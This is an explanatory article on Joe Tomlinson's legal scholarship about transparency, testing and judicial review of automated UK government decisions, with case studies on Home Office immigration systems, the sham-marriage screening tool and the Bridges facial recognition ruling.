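# Joe Tomlinson on transparency, accountability and redress for automated government decisions

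## Tomlinson's starting point and the Home Office systems behind his case

Joe Tomlinson is a British legal scholar who works on administrative justice, which covers how the state makes decisions about individuals and how they can challenge those decisions. He is Professor of Administrative Law at King's College London and leads the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, with Jed Meers. He previously taught at the University of York, and from 2017 he was also Research Director of the Public Law Project, a legal charity of which he is now a trustee. According to his King's College London staff profile, *Professor Joe Tomlinson*, courts at every level in England and Wales have cited his work, and he won the Philip Leverhulme Prize in Law in 2023.

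Since 2019 Tomlinson has written, often with co-authors, about automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make an official decision or to inform the official who makes it. The software ranges from simple rules to machine learning. British judges and Parliament built public law around human officials who read a file, think about it and write a letter. Tomlinson asks what happens to that law when software does part of the work. The safeguards he relies on are disclosure of the systems, testing before use, human review, and challenge in the courts.

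### Automated decisions and the law that governs them

Suppose a resident asks the local council for a parking permit. Under full automation, software compares the address on the form with the council's tax records and issues or refuses the permit without an official looking at it. Under partial automation, the software sorts, scores or recommends (for example, by marking the application as doubtful), and an officer takes the final decision. The distinction is less clear in practice. Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens point out in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* that a computer's output can sway an official who is free to ignore it, because people tend to trust such outputs too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

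If the council refuses the permit, the resident may have a right of appeal. A tribunal hearing an appeal can usually consider the merits and replace the council's decision with its own. Judicial review is narrower because the court considers only whether the council acted lawfully. If it did not, the council must normally decide again, and it may refuse again if it does so lawfully.

Four grounds of judicial review matter most for ADM, and the permit example illustrates all of them. A public body must take account of relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones, so the form is a problem if it has no field for the tenancy agreement that proves where the resident lives. An official with discretion may follow a policy but must stay open to exceptional cases; an officer who refuses every application the software marks as doubtful has fettered that discretion. Under the duty of inquiry,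 also called the Tameside duty after a 1976 House of Lords case, the council must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs, which may mean asking a resident who moved last week why the tax record is blank. Procedural fairness generally requires the council to tell someone it suspects of fraud what it suspects, and to listen to the reply.

Tomlinson and colleagues regard litigation as a last resort and would much prefer departments to get their systems right from the start. But they think effective judicial review is essential because some systems will go wrong.

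### From online courts to automated decisions

Tomlinson began by studying effects of technology other than ADM. *Justice in the Digital State* (Tomlinson, 2019) covered three: campaigners raising money online to pay for judicial reviews, the government's programme to move tribunals online, and civil servants' use of "agile" design, in which a team builds a service in small pieces, tests them on users and revises as it goes. In a footnote, he described administrative decision-making as an important area that he had left out and that needed its own detailed study.

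In that book, Tomlinson complained that public lawyers had plenty of theories about the system but few facts, a concern that carried over into everything he wrote later. There was little systematic evidence even on why immigration appeals succeed. The book's last pages also mention, as a sign of what was coming, a new Home Office scheme that automatically checked applicants against tax and welfare databases.

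That scheme was the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens already living in the UK could apply to stay after Brexit. The Public Law Project published Tomlinson's report on it, *Quick and Uneasy justice*, on 16 July 2019. Tomlinson (2019) called the scheme "a giant experiment in administrative justice" and argued that it continued a drift towards speed at the expense of safeguards. He expected individual experiences of the same process to diverge further. He also acknowledged that automated checks cost little and that applicants care a great deal about quick answers. A few months later, Tomlinson and Welsh (2019) added that digital systems could also yield more detailed data from which government might learn. The July report contained no new empirical evidence. Tomlinson worked from the scheme's design and the Home Office's own test results, so the grievances he listed were mostly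 forecasts.

Tomlinson and Jack Maxwell, a barrister, made the idea of an experiment the theme of their 2022 book, *Experiments in Automating Immigration Systems*, which examines the Settlement Scheme alongside two older Home Office systems. They summarised what they thought the cases had in common in an essay for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University, *Experimental automation in the UK immigration system*. It describes a department that deploys a novel system in the hope of cheaper, quicker and more accurate decisions, with little evidence that it will deliver them and little thought for the risks. When the system harms people, they wrote, the department does not do enough to put things right, and the courts are left "to muddle through". From this pattern they derived their precautionary approach, under which government would guard against the risks of automation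 instead of experimenting on the people affected.

The three cases fit the pattern to very different degrees.

### Voice recognition in English tests

From 2011 most applicants for student visas had to pass an approved English test. One approved test was the Test of English for International Communication, which the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran through centres across Britain. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating, including by stand-ins who took the speaking test for candidates. At the Home Office's request, ETS ran voice recognition software over its stored recordings to find voices that appeared in more than one candidate's test.

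The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) is the best official account of what followed. Candidates had taken 66,471 tests between 2011 and 2014, 58,458 of them in the UK. The software flagged 88% of the recordings as possible cheating. Two trained listeners independently checked each flagged recording. They agreed with the software in 58% of cases and had at least some doubt about the other 42%. ETS then reclassified some results to match the general pattern at the test centre concerned. In the end, it classed 33,663 UK results as "invalid" and 22,476 as "questionable", and cleared 2,222.

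The Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results wherever it could identify them. People with questionable results had to retake a test and attend an interview if they wanted to extend their stay. The process was partly automated, with human checks at two stages, but the officials at the end of the process could not check ETS's classifications themselves.

Nobody could say with much confidence how often the system was wrong, because ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before and ran neither a pilot nor a control group. An expert for the National Union of Students suggested in 2015 that the software could have erred in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office commissioned its own expert only in 2016, after two years of revoking visas. He estimated that well under 1% of people had been wrongly identified, but he had to start from a 2%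 error rate taken from a pilot on a different ETS test. Neither expert knew what software ETS had used. The auditors found some odd results, including 100 "invalid" speaking tests with scores too low for study in the UK, when a hired stand-in would be expected to score higher.

By March 2019, at least 11,356 people whose immigration records were flagged in the affair had left the country, 2,468 of them by enforced removal, although the National Audit Office warns that some may have left for unrelated reasons. Tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals, and individuals won about 40% of them at first instance. Many won on human rights grounds such as family life, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate. The Home Office analysed only its first 385 defeats. The person proved their innocence in 17% of these, and the department failed to prove cheating in 57%. Some people could appeal only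 from abroad until the courts ruled in December 2017 that this did not protect their rights.

Later rulings have made it hard to blame the affair on bad software. In March 2022, two months after Public Law Project (2022) hosted the launch of Maxwell and Tomlinson's book, the Upper Tribunal, which hears second-stage immigration appeals, re-examined the evidence in a case known as *DK and RK*. It found no proper basis for a false positive rate above 3%, and held that the ETS evidence, if nothing credible contradicted it, was "amply sufficient" to prove cheating. This is a strong finding against the much higher estimates of error, but if 3% of the invalid UK results were wrong, that would still be about 1,000 tests.

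The National Audit Office separated these two issues in 2019. It accepted that cheating had been widespread, but its head, Amyas Morse, still thought the Home Office should have taken "an equally vigorous approach to protecting those who did not cheat".

 

Maxwell and Tomlinson's case is strongest on the same point. Using untested software, going two years without an expert opinion and giving people a right to be heard only late would be faults even if ETS had been right about nearly everyone.

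The litigation continues. In June 2026, in *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office*, Mrs Justice Williams (2026) considered the cases of three men who are claiming damages. Other claims had settled. She said the Home Office had cancelled or refused permission to stay in more than 40,000 cases. Two of the men had won their appeals, and she ruled that the department could not accuse them of fraud again. It may still accuse the third, Mosaraf Hossain. A tribunal dismissed his appeal in April 2019, but the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision and sent the case back for a fresh hearing. The day before that hearing, the Home Office granted him permission to stay, which ended the appeal and left no standing decision on whether he had cheated.

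People who successfully challenge a cheating allegation get a modest remedy. Under the Home Office's *Implementing appeals* (2026), a person in the UK who wins on that allegation alone, where it was the only ground of refusal, gets six months' permission to stay and must use that time to apply under another category or leave. Someone already abroad can apply to return without paying a fee.

### The visa streaming tool

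Much less is on the public record about the second system. The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law and justice, traces its disclosure to a July 2017 report by David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Bolt reported that the Home Office's visa section had been developing and rolling out a "streaming tool" since 2015 to assess the perceived risk of each application. The tool used details of the applicant, including nationality, to give the application a green, amber or red rating, which determined how closely an official examined it. The official still made the decision, so the process was only partly automated.

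The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, sought judicial review with the help of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights. They argued that the tool discriminated by race and reinforced its own results, because refusals of one nationality raised that nationality's risk rating, which led to closer scrutiny and more refusals. In August 2020, before the court heard the case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool, without accepting the allegations. The charity called it a "racist visa algorithm" in its announcement, which the Public Law Project's *Experiments in automating immigration systems* (2022) links to.

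Because the case ended there, no court ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory. The people at risk were applicants of the nationalities it rated badly, but a red rating did not itself refuse anyone, and it is hard to say how many of them would have got a visa without it. The case is weaker evidence of harm to individuals than the English-test affair, but it is a fairly good example of a department abandoning a system when faced with defending it in court.

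### The EU Settlement Scheme

The Settlement Scheme had a more generous purpose. Applicants with five years' continuous residence could get settled status, which is permanent, and those with less could get pre-settled status, which is temporary. Applicants first proved their identity, usually with a phone app that scanned their passport chip and then their face, and filled in an online form.

The next steps were automated. The system sent the person's name, date of birth and National Insurance number to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, and to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits. At the DWP, a "Citizen Matching Layer" identified the person and searched the department's records. The data sent back to the Home Office included dates of employment and taxable pay from HMRC, and the type of benefit and dates of the claim from the DWP. A Home Office algorithm,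 which officials called "business logic", then worked out how long the person had lived continuously in the UK. The algorithm had not been published when Tomlinson wrote.

The caseworker and the applicant then saw one of three results. A pass meant five years' residence, a partial pass meant less, and a fail meant that the data matched no existing record. Applicants who wanted settled status but had not passed could upload or post other evidence, such as documents covering the missing months, for a caseworker to consider. As Tomlinson understood it, the Home Office did not retain the checks, so an applicant with a partial pass had no audit trail to show what the databases had got wrong.

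In the last and largest trial, in early 2019, the Home Office received 200,420 applications and had decided 187,959 of them by mid-April. It granted settled status in 69% of these and pre-settled status in 31%, and refused nobody. Tomlinson was wary of reading too much into the trials' promising results, because the earlier ones had drawn mainly on health service and university staff, whose records are likely to be easy to match.

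Tomlinson expected the checks to work less well for other people. Critics thought DWP's data was poorer than HMRC's, and vulnerable people are more likely to appear in DWP's records. HMRC did not share its child benefit and tax credit records, which put women at greater risk of not passing. Children would rarely pass because they have no National Insurance number. Most of these people risked getting a lesser status than they were owed, or facing a slower and more demanding route to the right one. In the second trial, the Home Office had completed eleven reviews for people who had received pre-settled status and wanted settled status, and ten of them succeeded. Eleven cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a system with no refusals can still give people the wrong status.

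The scheme is the weakest of the three examples of failure, because the Home Office was not forced to withdraw these checks and the software could not reject an applicant by itself. Tomlinson was most concerned about people who did not apply in time, a problem he wrote that the design "effectively stores" "for another day". The main deadline for most EU citizens already in the country passed on 30 June 2021, and the Home Office then had to start judging people's reasons for applying late as well as their years of residence.

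## Transparency: disclosure duties and public registers

The public learned about the visa streaming tool from an inspector's report, about two years after the Home Office began developing it. In a January column for lawyers, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) described this sort of secrecy as normal. They wrote that government was using algorithms in tax, welfare, policing, immigration and child protection but published nothing systematic about how or why it bought, built and used them. They suggested several reasons. Officials may fear that people will use the details to cheat, or that disclosure will hurt a supplier's business. Sometimes nobody kept proper records, or the official who understood the system has moved on.

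Maxwell and Tomlinson's first objection is that someone who doesn't know that software shaped a decision cannot tell whether the software treated them unlawfully, and so has no basis for a challenge. Charities and researchers, who might otherwise spot a pattern, depend on anecdotes and on requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds. These requests take a lot of work, produce fragments of information, and may expose a fault only after the system has dealt with thousands of people. Secrecy also keeps cases away from the courts, so judges get few chances to say how the law applies to automated systems, and civil servants and the public remain unsure of their duties and rights.

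They proposed that an automated system should, in principle, be "as open as" the laws and policies of the government that uses it. This is demanding if read literally, since anyone can read a statute without first showing that it has harmed them. But the column also refers to "proportionate" transparency and does not specify which systems government could properly keep secret.

### What disclosure can cure

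Opacity is the difficulty of finding out or understanding how a system reaches its outputs. In their 2020 article on evidence, Tomlinson and colleagues drew on work by the researcher Jenna Burrell to distinguish three types. Intentional opacity arises when someone chooses to conceal how the system works. Illiterate opacity arises because few people can read code. Intrinsic opacity arises when the process is too complex to follow, sometimes even for the people who run it. A single system can be opaque in all three ways.

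Disclosure removes intentional opacity, more or less by definition. It helps with illiterate opacity only if the person who receives the code can find an expert to explain it. Where the opacity is intrinsic, an outsider may learn very little even from the complete code, and will usually learn more from the system's inputs and outputs. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a spectrum from systems whose inputs and outputs are all visible to those where outsiders see only the results. Some councils' systems for identifying families in need are near the second end, because the families supply no information themselves and first encounter the system through its consequences.

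They also concede a point to automation. A court can in principle examine an algorithm, whereas nobody can look inside an official's head.

### The sham-marriage tool

The Home Office's screening of proposed marriages is a clear case of intentional opacity. In *The Home Office Laboratory*, the opening chapter of the 2022 book, Maxwell writes that the department has used an automated system since at least 2015 to look for sham marriages, in which couples with no genuine relationship marry to get round immigration controls.

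Judge Zachary Citron's Upper Tribunal decision in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) describes the procedure. Registrars must refer a proposed marriage to the Home Office if, broadly, one of the couple is neither British nor Irish, lacks settled status, and either has only limited immigration status or has not shown that they are exempt. Registrars in England and Wales send the couple's details electronically, along with any report of their own suspicions, and the tool assesses the couple against eight criteria. Staff apply the same criteria by hand to referrals from Scotland and Northern Ireland. A couple who pass can marry after the ordinary notice period, but if they fail, the Home Office extends the period and investigates.

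Failing does not itself prevent the marriage, but it can lead to compulsory interviews and demands for extensive evidence, as Tomlinson and Maxwell describe in their essay for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. A couple whom the Home Office considers uncooperative cannot marry and must start again, even if their relationship is genuine. Officials reportedly deemed one couple uncooperative for not producing six months of statements from a four-month-old bank account. Maxwell reports that over twelve months in 2019 and 2020, the department received 16,600 notifications involving a non-European national and investigated 1,299 of them, or about 8%.

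The Public Law Project asked for the criteria in November 2020. The Home Office has since disclosed three: the registrar's observations of the couple, the number of trips they have taken together, and their age difference. The other five remain secret. The department also released a redacted equality impact assessment. According to it, developers trained the model in 2018–19 and nationality is not among the criteria. When the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported on the assessment, Maxwell told it that the department's analysis of the risks looked "inadequate".

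A graph in that assessment is the main evidence that results differed by nationality. Tomlinson analysed it in a witness statement, which the First-tier Tribunal quoted at length in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). Couples that included a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian national failed 20% to 25% of the time, compared with about 15% for couples with a Pakistani partner and 10% for those with an Indian partner. openDemocracy later reported a Public Law Project finding that the Home Office was almost twice as likely to investigate a marriage involving an Albanian as one involving a Bangladeshi, the nationality with the next highest rate.

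Tomlinson called the graph a "prima facie indication" of indirect discrimination, where a rule does not mention a group but puts its members at a disadvantage. That description seems fair. His comparison of the failure rates with the number of migrants of each nationality in the UK was weaker, because the size of a community is little guide to what share of its couples should fail. He accepted that the population data was not directly relevant.

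Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who also gave evidence, listed other explanations for the gap. Registrars may be readier to suspect some couples. Past investigators may have been too, and the model would then have learned the same pattern from their decisions. A large age difference may be a warning sign in most communities but ordinary in others. The rate of sham marriage may also really differ by nationality. Binns thought outsiders could investigate much of this without seeing the model's inner workings. A list of inputs is enough to look for direct discrimination, and results broken down by group are enough to start looking for indirect discrimination.

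The tribunal refused to order disclosure on 1 February 2023 because of concerns about gaming, but accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination". On 17 February, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public Law Project announces legal challenge against Home Office algorithm*, the charity announced a separate challenge to the tool itself. Local Government Lawyer reports that its letter before claim alleged discrimination, a breach of data protection law and a failure to meet the Public Sector Equality Duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. The Home Office would not discuss the specifics with the BBC for *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. The charity's own announcement, Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, relies on the tribunal's remark, but the tribunal was deciding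 an information request. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the public body can justify it. No court seems to have ruled on whether the Home Office can, and no judgment in the challenge appears to have been published.

### The common law route

Freedom of information is only one way to find out about a system. In the column, Maxwell and Tomlinson turned to older principles developed by judges. If officials use a policy to guide their discretion, they must generally publish it; the Court of Appeal called it "the antithesis of good government" to keep one in a drawer. Maxwell and Tomlinson saw no reason to treat a policy written in code differently. Procedural fairness can also require disclosure, because without some account of the software a person may be unable to answer the case against them or understand the reasons for a decision.

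Three cases show how far this can go. In *Eisai* (2008), NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, had recommended a company's drugs only for fairly serious Alzheimer's. It relied on a spreadsheet that modelled whether the drugs were worth their cost, and gave the company a read-only copy. Experts agreed that the company needed a copy it could run to do some important checks, which involve changing an assumption to see how much the result changes. The Court of Appeal held that withholding one was unfair.

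In *Savva* (2010), a council used a points system to help set a woman's budget for care but told her only the total. The Court of Appeal said she had no means of checking the figure. At a minimum, the council had to list her services with their assumed hourly costs and publish the points system online in a form people could use. In *Ames* (2018), the Legal Aid Agency based the fees it offered for a criminal defence on a "calculator" that it refused to show anyone. The High Court found the refusal "untenable" and ordered the agency to disclose the calculator and make the decision again.

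All three systems were simple enough for disclosure to work. None used machine learning, and an expert with the spreadsheet or calculator could see how it produced its result.

A year later, Maxwell and Tomlinson argued in *Government Models, Decision-Making, and the Public Law Presumption of Disclosure* that such cases together establish a general presumption of disclosure. They defined a model as any simplified representation of part of the world, from an equation for fish stocks to a score for the risk of crime. They set out three stages.

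At the first stage, the presumption applies if the model plays an important role in the use of a power that might affect someone's rights or interests. Broadly, it is enough that the model could change the outcome. At the second stage, government must disclose enough for people to mount a meaningful challenge and for a court to assess it. This need not include a working copy of the model. Criminal solicitors who had successfully challenged one government decision because government hid its modelling lost a second case in 2015, when the assumptions were already public and they could criticise them without running the model. At the third stage, government can refuse disclosure if it has a good enough reason.

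The presumption is the authors' own synthesis of cases that rest on different grounds. *Eisai* is about fair consultation and *Savva* about reasons, while *Ames* relies on unfairness, irrationality and the duty to publish policies. A judge could follow all of them without accepting a general rule for government models. The authors are suitably modest about this, acknowledging that judicial review is not the best way to deal with opacity and that some claimants may gain nothing from seeing a model. The title of the summary on the charity's website, *Government must disclose its decision-making models* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2021), is bolder than the argument supports.

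### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

Objections about delay and expense are the easiest to answer. NICE said that releasing the working spreadsheet would add two or three months, but its appraisal had already taken about two and a half years, and the Court of Appeal was not persuaded. In *Savva*, the judges accepted that explaining budgets to some 5,000 people would be a real expense but still required it. The judges did allow some practical limits, such as letting NICE set deadlines and restrict the length of submissions.

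Confidential material raises a harder problem. NICE owed no legal duty of confidence in *Eisai*, but in *Servier* (2009) it had expressly promised a researcher not to release his model. The judge did not let NICE simply break that promise, but held that it should make such promises only in exceptional cases, keep them as narrow as possible, and take all reasonable steps to get permission to disclose. NICE lost because it had only exchanged occasional letters with the researcher, when it should have met him and looked for a solution. Courts can also order redactions, or let a party's advisers see the material under strict undertakings. Commercial secrecy therefore rarely justifies a complete refusal, although the undertakings may keep the material from everyone outside the case.

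Gaming means changing one's behaviour or answers to get a better result from the system. Maxwell and Tomlinson's article mentions it as a reason councils gave for hiding their points systems. Their third stage, however, deals only with cost and confidentiality, so the argument does not answer the gaming objection, on which the Public Law Project lost the sham-marriage case.

The Freedom of Information Act lets a public body withhold information if releasing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control or the prevention of crime, unless the public interest favours release. Tomlinson told the First-tier Tribunal that gaming should not become a "blanket excuse" for withholding information. People cannot change some characteristics, and changing others often takes a good deal of effort. Without the weights, which the charity had not requested, nobody would know whether that effort had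 helped. Tomlinson wanted the Home Office to consider whether people could game each criterion and how likely they were to try. He also pointed out that it had already released some criteria that people could in theory manipulate.

The tribunal, which had the secret criteria in documents closed to the charity, disagreed. It thought people could be expected to adapt their behaviour or their answers. It also gave weight to the fact that an investigation, not the tool, determines the outcome for a couple, and it pointed to other remedies, including data protection rights and judicial review.

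The Upper Tribunal dismissed the charity's appeal in February 2024, more than three years after the original request. Judge Citron noted that neither Tomlinson nor Binns had seen the secret criteria or was an expert on sham marriages. His best point was that they had concentrated on people who change their behaviour, and had said less about people who lie or about criminal gangs that pick couples to suit the criteria. An organiser can choose two people of the same age, for example, even though a couple cannot alter the gap between their ages.

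That is a good answer to the claim that fixed characteristics are safe to publish, but it does not show that gaming is likely. The Upper Tribunal could intervene only if the first tribunal had made an error of law. Citron accepted that there was no evidence that anyone had changed their conduct after the Home Office released the first three criteria. He also said that the first tribunal should have dealt with the exemptions that, according to the charity, largely remove data protection rights in immigration matters, but he did not think this changed the result.

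The ruling leaves the common law argument open. A document released under freedom of information is available to anyone, including gangs, whereas a judge hearing a couple's own case could restrict who sees the criteria. But the couple would first have to know about the tool and be willing to sue over it.

### Two registers

A public register could at least tell people that a tool exists. In the 2020 column, Maxwell and Tomlinson said the Public Law Project planned to work with others to "track automation in government". The charity launched its Tracking Automated Government register on 9 February 2023. Public Law Project (2023) announced that the register covered 41 tools, and by October it covered 55. Users can look up a public body and see which tools it uses, what is known about how they work, and whether they may affect some groups more than others. The register also flags tools that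 the public body has not assessed for equality or data protection.

Tomlinson seems to have been involved in the register at the beginning. He was the charity's research director when he and Maxwell announced the plan, but he had left that post by November 2022 and was then an associate research fellow. The launch announcement credits "researchers at PLP" and does not name him. The register can fairly be called the charity's work, in line with an aim he had stated.

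Its figures support his complaint about secrecy. *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, a post by Stuart on the advice forum rightsnet, reports them as of August 2024. The charity rated 38 of the 55 tools low for transparency, 16 medium and one high. About 84% had become known, or properly understandable, only through freedom of information requests, and about half had a published government assessment of their effects on protected groups such as ethnic minorities or disabled people. The ratings are a campaigning charity's own and cover only the tools it found, so they are not a survey of government as a whole.

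The government has its own version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in and publish. The standard began as a voluntary scheme, and when the charity launched its register, the official register described only six tools in current use. Ministers made the standard compulsory for central government in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to departments and to the agencies that deal with the public. They must publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences a decision affecting people. The policy expressly includes tools that automate only part of a decision by sorting or scoring cases. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*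 (2025) describes a phased rollout in which each organisation first lists its tools.

Councils and police forces remain outside the duty. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request, the collection then held two policing records. Enforcement is also light. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) ties the duty to the approval of some spending, but a department that answers "no" must explain why and will not automatically lose the money.

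The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. A department may leave out details that could help people game a tool, endanger national security or expose commercial secrets, although under the policy it should use the commercial exemption with care and publish a vaguer description where it can. These exemptions make the standard much weaker in the hardest cases. The sham-marriage tool is clearly within the standard's scope, but the Home Office could publish a record without the same five criteria, on grounds that two tribunals have already upheld.

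Use of the standard has nonetheless grown considerably. By 2026 there were 125 published records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had also met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year. The target did not cover their associated public bodies or tools that nobody had identified. The official collection now has more entries than the charity's register had in 2024, but the totals are not directly comparable because the official one also includes chatbots that make no decisions. The charity looks for what officials have left out of the records they write about their own tools.

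### What Tomlinson has called for

Tomlinson has argued for openness more often than for any particular register. The column sets a standard but doesn't propose a law to enforce it. The 2021 article relies on judges, and mentions a central public record of government models only in a footnote, as "one proposal". In his witness statement, he cited the government's standard as a sign that officials shared his concerns, and asked for the criteria of one tool. None of these works calls for a register required by statute.

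Tomlinson came closest in his foreword to *The Computer Says So*, a report by the human rights lawyer Schwarzmann (2024) that compares automation in the British, Canadian and American immigration systems. Schwarzmann wants the law to require departments to publish impact assessments and transparency records before they deploy a tool, and to update them regularly. The government's standard requires a record only once a tool reaches the pilot stage, when it may already be affecting people. She would also require officials to tell people when and how a tool was used in their case. She represents migrants, and none of her clients had ever received such a notice.

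Tomlinson wrote that the report makes "a powerful case" for more proactive regulation, better monitoring and transparency, and stronger independent oversight, among other things. He clearly endorses her general direction, but he did not single out disclosure before deployment, so presenting that duty as his own proposal would go too far.

### Public data gaps

Even a perfect description of the sham-marriage tool would not show how it affects people. Someone has to collect the results, and the Freedom of Information Act covers only information that a public body already holds. A request can also fail when the body does hold the information. The Public Law Project also asked for the analysis behind the nationality graph. The first tribunal thought that more material probably existed but said that the original request did not cover it. The Upper Tribunal held that neither tribunal could deal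 with the point because the Information Commissioner, who rules on complaints about such requests, had forgotten to decide it.

Tomlinson has since turned to this problem, including in a 2023 article with Jed Meers and Cassie Somers-Joce, *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*. A public data gap exists where government could collect or publish data on how a public service performs or whom it affects, but does not. In *The Laws of Public Data Gaps*, Tomlinson, Coakley and colleagues (2025) argue that public lawyers have worried a great deal about government collecting too much data and largely neglected the opposite problem. Digital systems make it easy to record how a service is working, yet public bodies often fail to collect basic facts. In an example from Tomlinson's earlier work, the Home Office did not keep the Settlement Scheme's automated checks.

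The authors connect these gaps to existing law, including rationality, equality, access to justice and duties to keep records. They also recognise privacy and data protection concerns. Checking a tool for discrimination usually requires data on people's nationality, ethnicity or disability, and migrants may have good reason not to want the Home Office to hold more information about them. Schwarzmann would require departments to collect such data to monitor for bias.

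For the sham-marriage tool, the most useful figures would be the number of couples of each nationality who fail and the share of those couples whose marriages investigators then find to be sham. The tool would be hard to defend if Albanian couples failed twice as often as others but investigators cleared nearly all of them. It would be much easier to defend if investigators found shams at the same rate among failing couples of every nationality, though Binns warns that the investigators may be biased too.

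## Testing before use and human review

Figures on how the sham-marriage tool treats each nationality come too late to help the couples it has already sorted. Maxwell and Tomlinson want government to look for problems earlier. Their essay for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice criticises the Home Office for deploying unproven systems and not repairing the harm. They add that these systems generally exist to benefit the government or the non-migrant population. Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, who may benefit from the drug and can drop out, a visa applicant cannot opt out and may gain little even if the system works.

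### The precautionary approach

Maxwell and Tomlinson do not want to ban automation. They accept that immigration officials are often inexperienced and overloaded, and that quicker, cheaper and more consistent decisions are worth having. The publisher's summary of their 2022 book describes the aim as letting society benefit without exposing individuals to "unacceptable risks". In the essay, they say that government must reduce the risks of injustice and is best placed to lead that work. A department should therefore look for and address the risks before it relies on a system, and may go ahead if the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither the essay nor the summary specifies how much risk is acceptable or who should decide.

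Tomlinson later called for more exploration of useful applications of AI, with due caution about their limits, in the Nuffield Foundation's July 2024 note *AI for Administrative Justice*. His questions included whether AI could improve appeals against unfair decisions and how public bodies could use chatbots fairly.

Tomlinson wrote the foreword to Schwarzmann's report on immigration systems, but the more specific rules it proposes are hers. She would have independent auditors check each tool for fairness, accuracy and bias, and would require departments to correct any faults before deploying it. She would also ban automated refusals and tools whose results nobody can explain, as Canada's immigration department already does.

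### What the equality duty requires

Maxwell and Tomlinson were most specific about testing in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (2020). They describe two ways in which an algorithm can discriminate. If developers train it mostly on data about one group, it may work less well for others. If the data reflect existing inequalities, it may repeat them. For example, software that learns from the records of a police force that stops black people more often may predict that black people will commit more crime. The people affected rarely have the code, the training data or the money for an expert, so someone else has to do the testing. Maxwell and Tomlinson argue that the law already requires government to do it.

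Their main authority is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police used software that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged its use in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018, arguing in part that the force had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty. He alleged that the force had never properly checked the software for bias, not that the software was biased. His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that bias was a feature of common facial recognition systems, but that he could not assess this one without seeing its training data.

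The High Court had found "an air of unreality" about the complaint, because there was no firm evidence of bias in this particular product. The Court of Appeal thought this took things in the wrong order. The duty exists to stop a public body from overlooking something it ought to know, and it requires the body to take reasonable steps to find out.

The force relied partly on its own statistics. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts from the system, of which 208 were false. Alerts were false 82% of the time for women and 66% of the time for men. He attributed the difference largely to two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. About 98% of both the correct and the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European", so he saw no racial bias either.

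But he did not know who had walked past the camera without setting it off. His figures imply about 205 false alerts for white north Europeans and three for everyone else. If 100,000 white north Europeans and 1,000 other people had passed, the false alert rate would be about 0.2% for the first group and 0.3% for the second. If 5,000 other people had passed, their rate would be only 0.06%. The same alerts could therefore be consistent with bias against either group. The force could not supply the missing numbers because, to protect people's privacy, it had deleted the data of almost everyone who did not match. The judges accepted this, but said that the software still needed testing for bias.

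A witness for the software's supplier said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact make-up was commercially sensitive. The judges thought the secrecy might be understandable, but they held that the force could not delegate its duty to a supplier. Two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match, but this did not help the force's case. The court noted that people also misidentify faces, and a human check does not show whether the software is biased.

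The ruling also supports Maxwell and Tomlinson's objection to experiments. The High Court had made some allowance because the police were running a trial. The Court of Appeal said the duty was the same in a trial and that, if anything, it was "all the more important" to gather information before or during one.

Maxwell and Tomlinson drew three lessons from the case. First, a public body must actively look for discrimination, at least where there is a credible risk of it. Second, judges may examine the quality of its inquiries more closely than usual. They normally intervene only if an inquiry was unreasonably thin, but here they asked whether the force had done everything it reasonably could. Third, a supplier's claim of confidentiality does not excuse a public body from making these inquiries.

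They also saw a wider trend of courts expecting governments to investigate their own systems. In *Ewert* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged psychological and risk assessments that researchers had developed mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he needed to show only some reason to doubt the assessments' accuracy, and that the government had acted unlawfully by not doing research that was well within its means. A Dutch court later considered SyRI, a secret system for detecting benefit fraud. It could not tell whether SyRI was biased, and counted that uncertainty against the government. The three rulings are consistent with the trend, but they are a small basis for it because they are few and rest on different laws: an equality duty, a statute about prisoners' records and the right to private life.

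The equality duty is also narrower than the precautionary approach. It concerns characteristics such as race and sex, so it would not by itself have required ETS to measure how often its voice recognition software was wrong. It also governs the process, so a public body that has investigated properly can decide how much weight to give its findings, although other parts of equality law may still prohibit the result. Maxwell and Tomlinson left open how much testing courts would require for a novel tool with no record of bias in similar systems, but they thought the reasoning in *Bridges* favoured a demanding standard.

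### The cost of waiting

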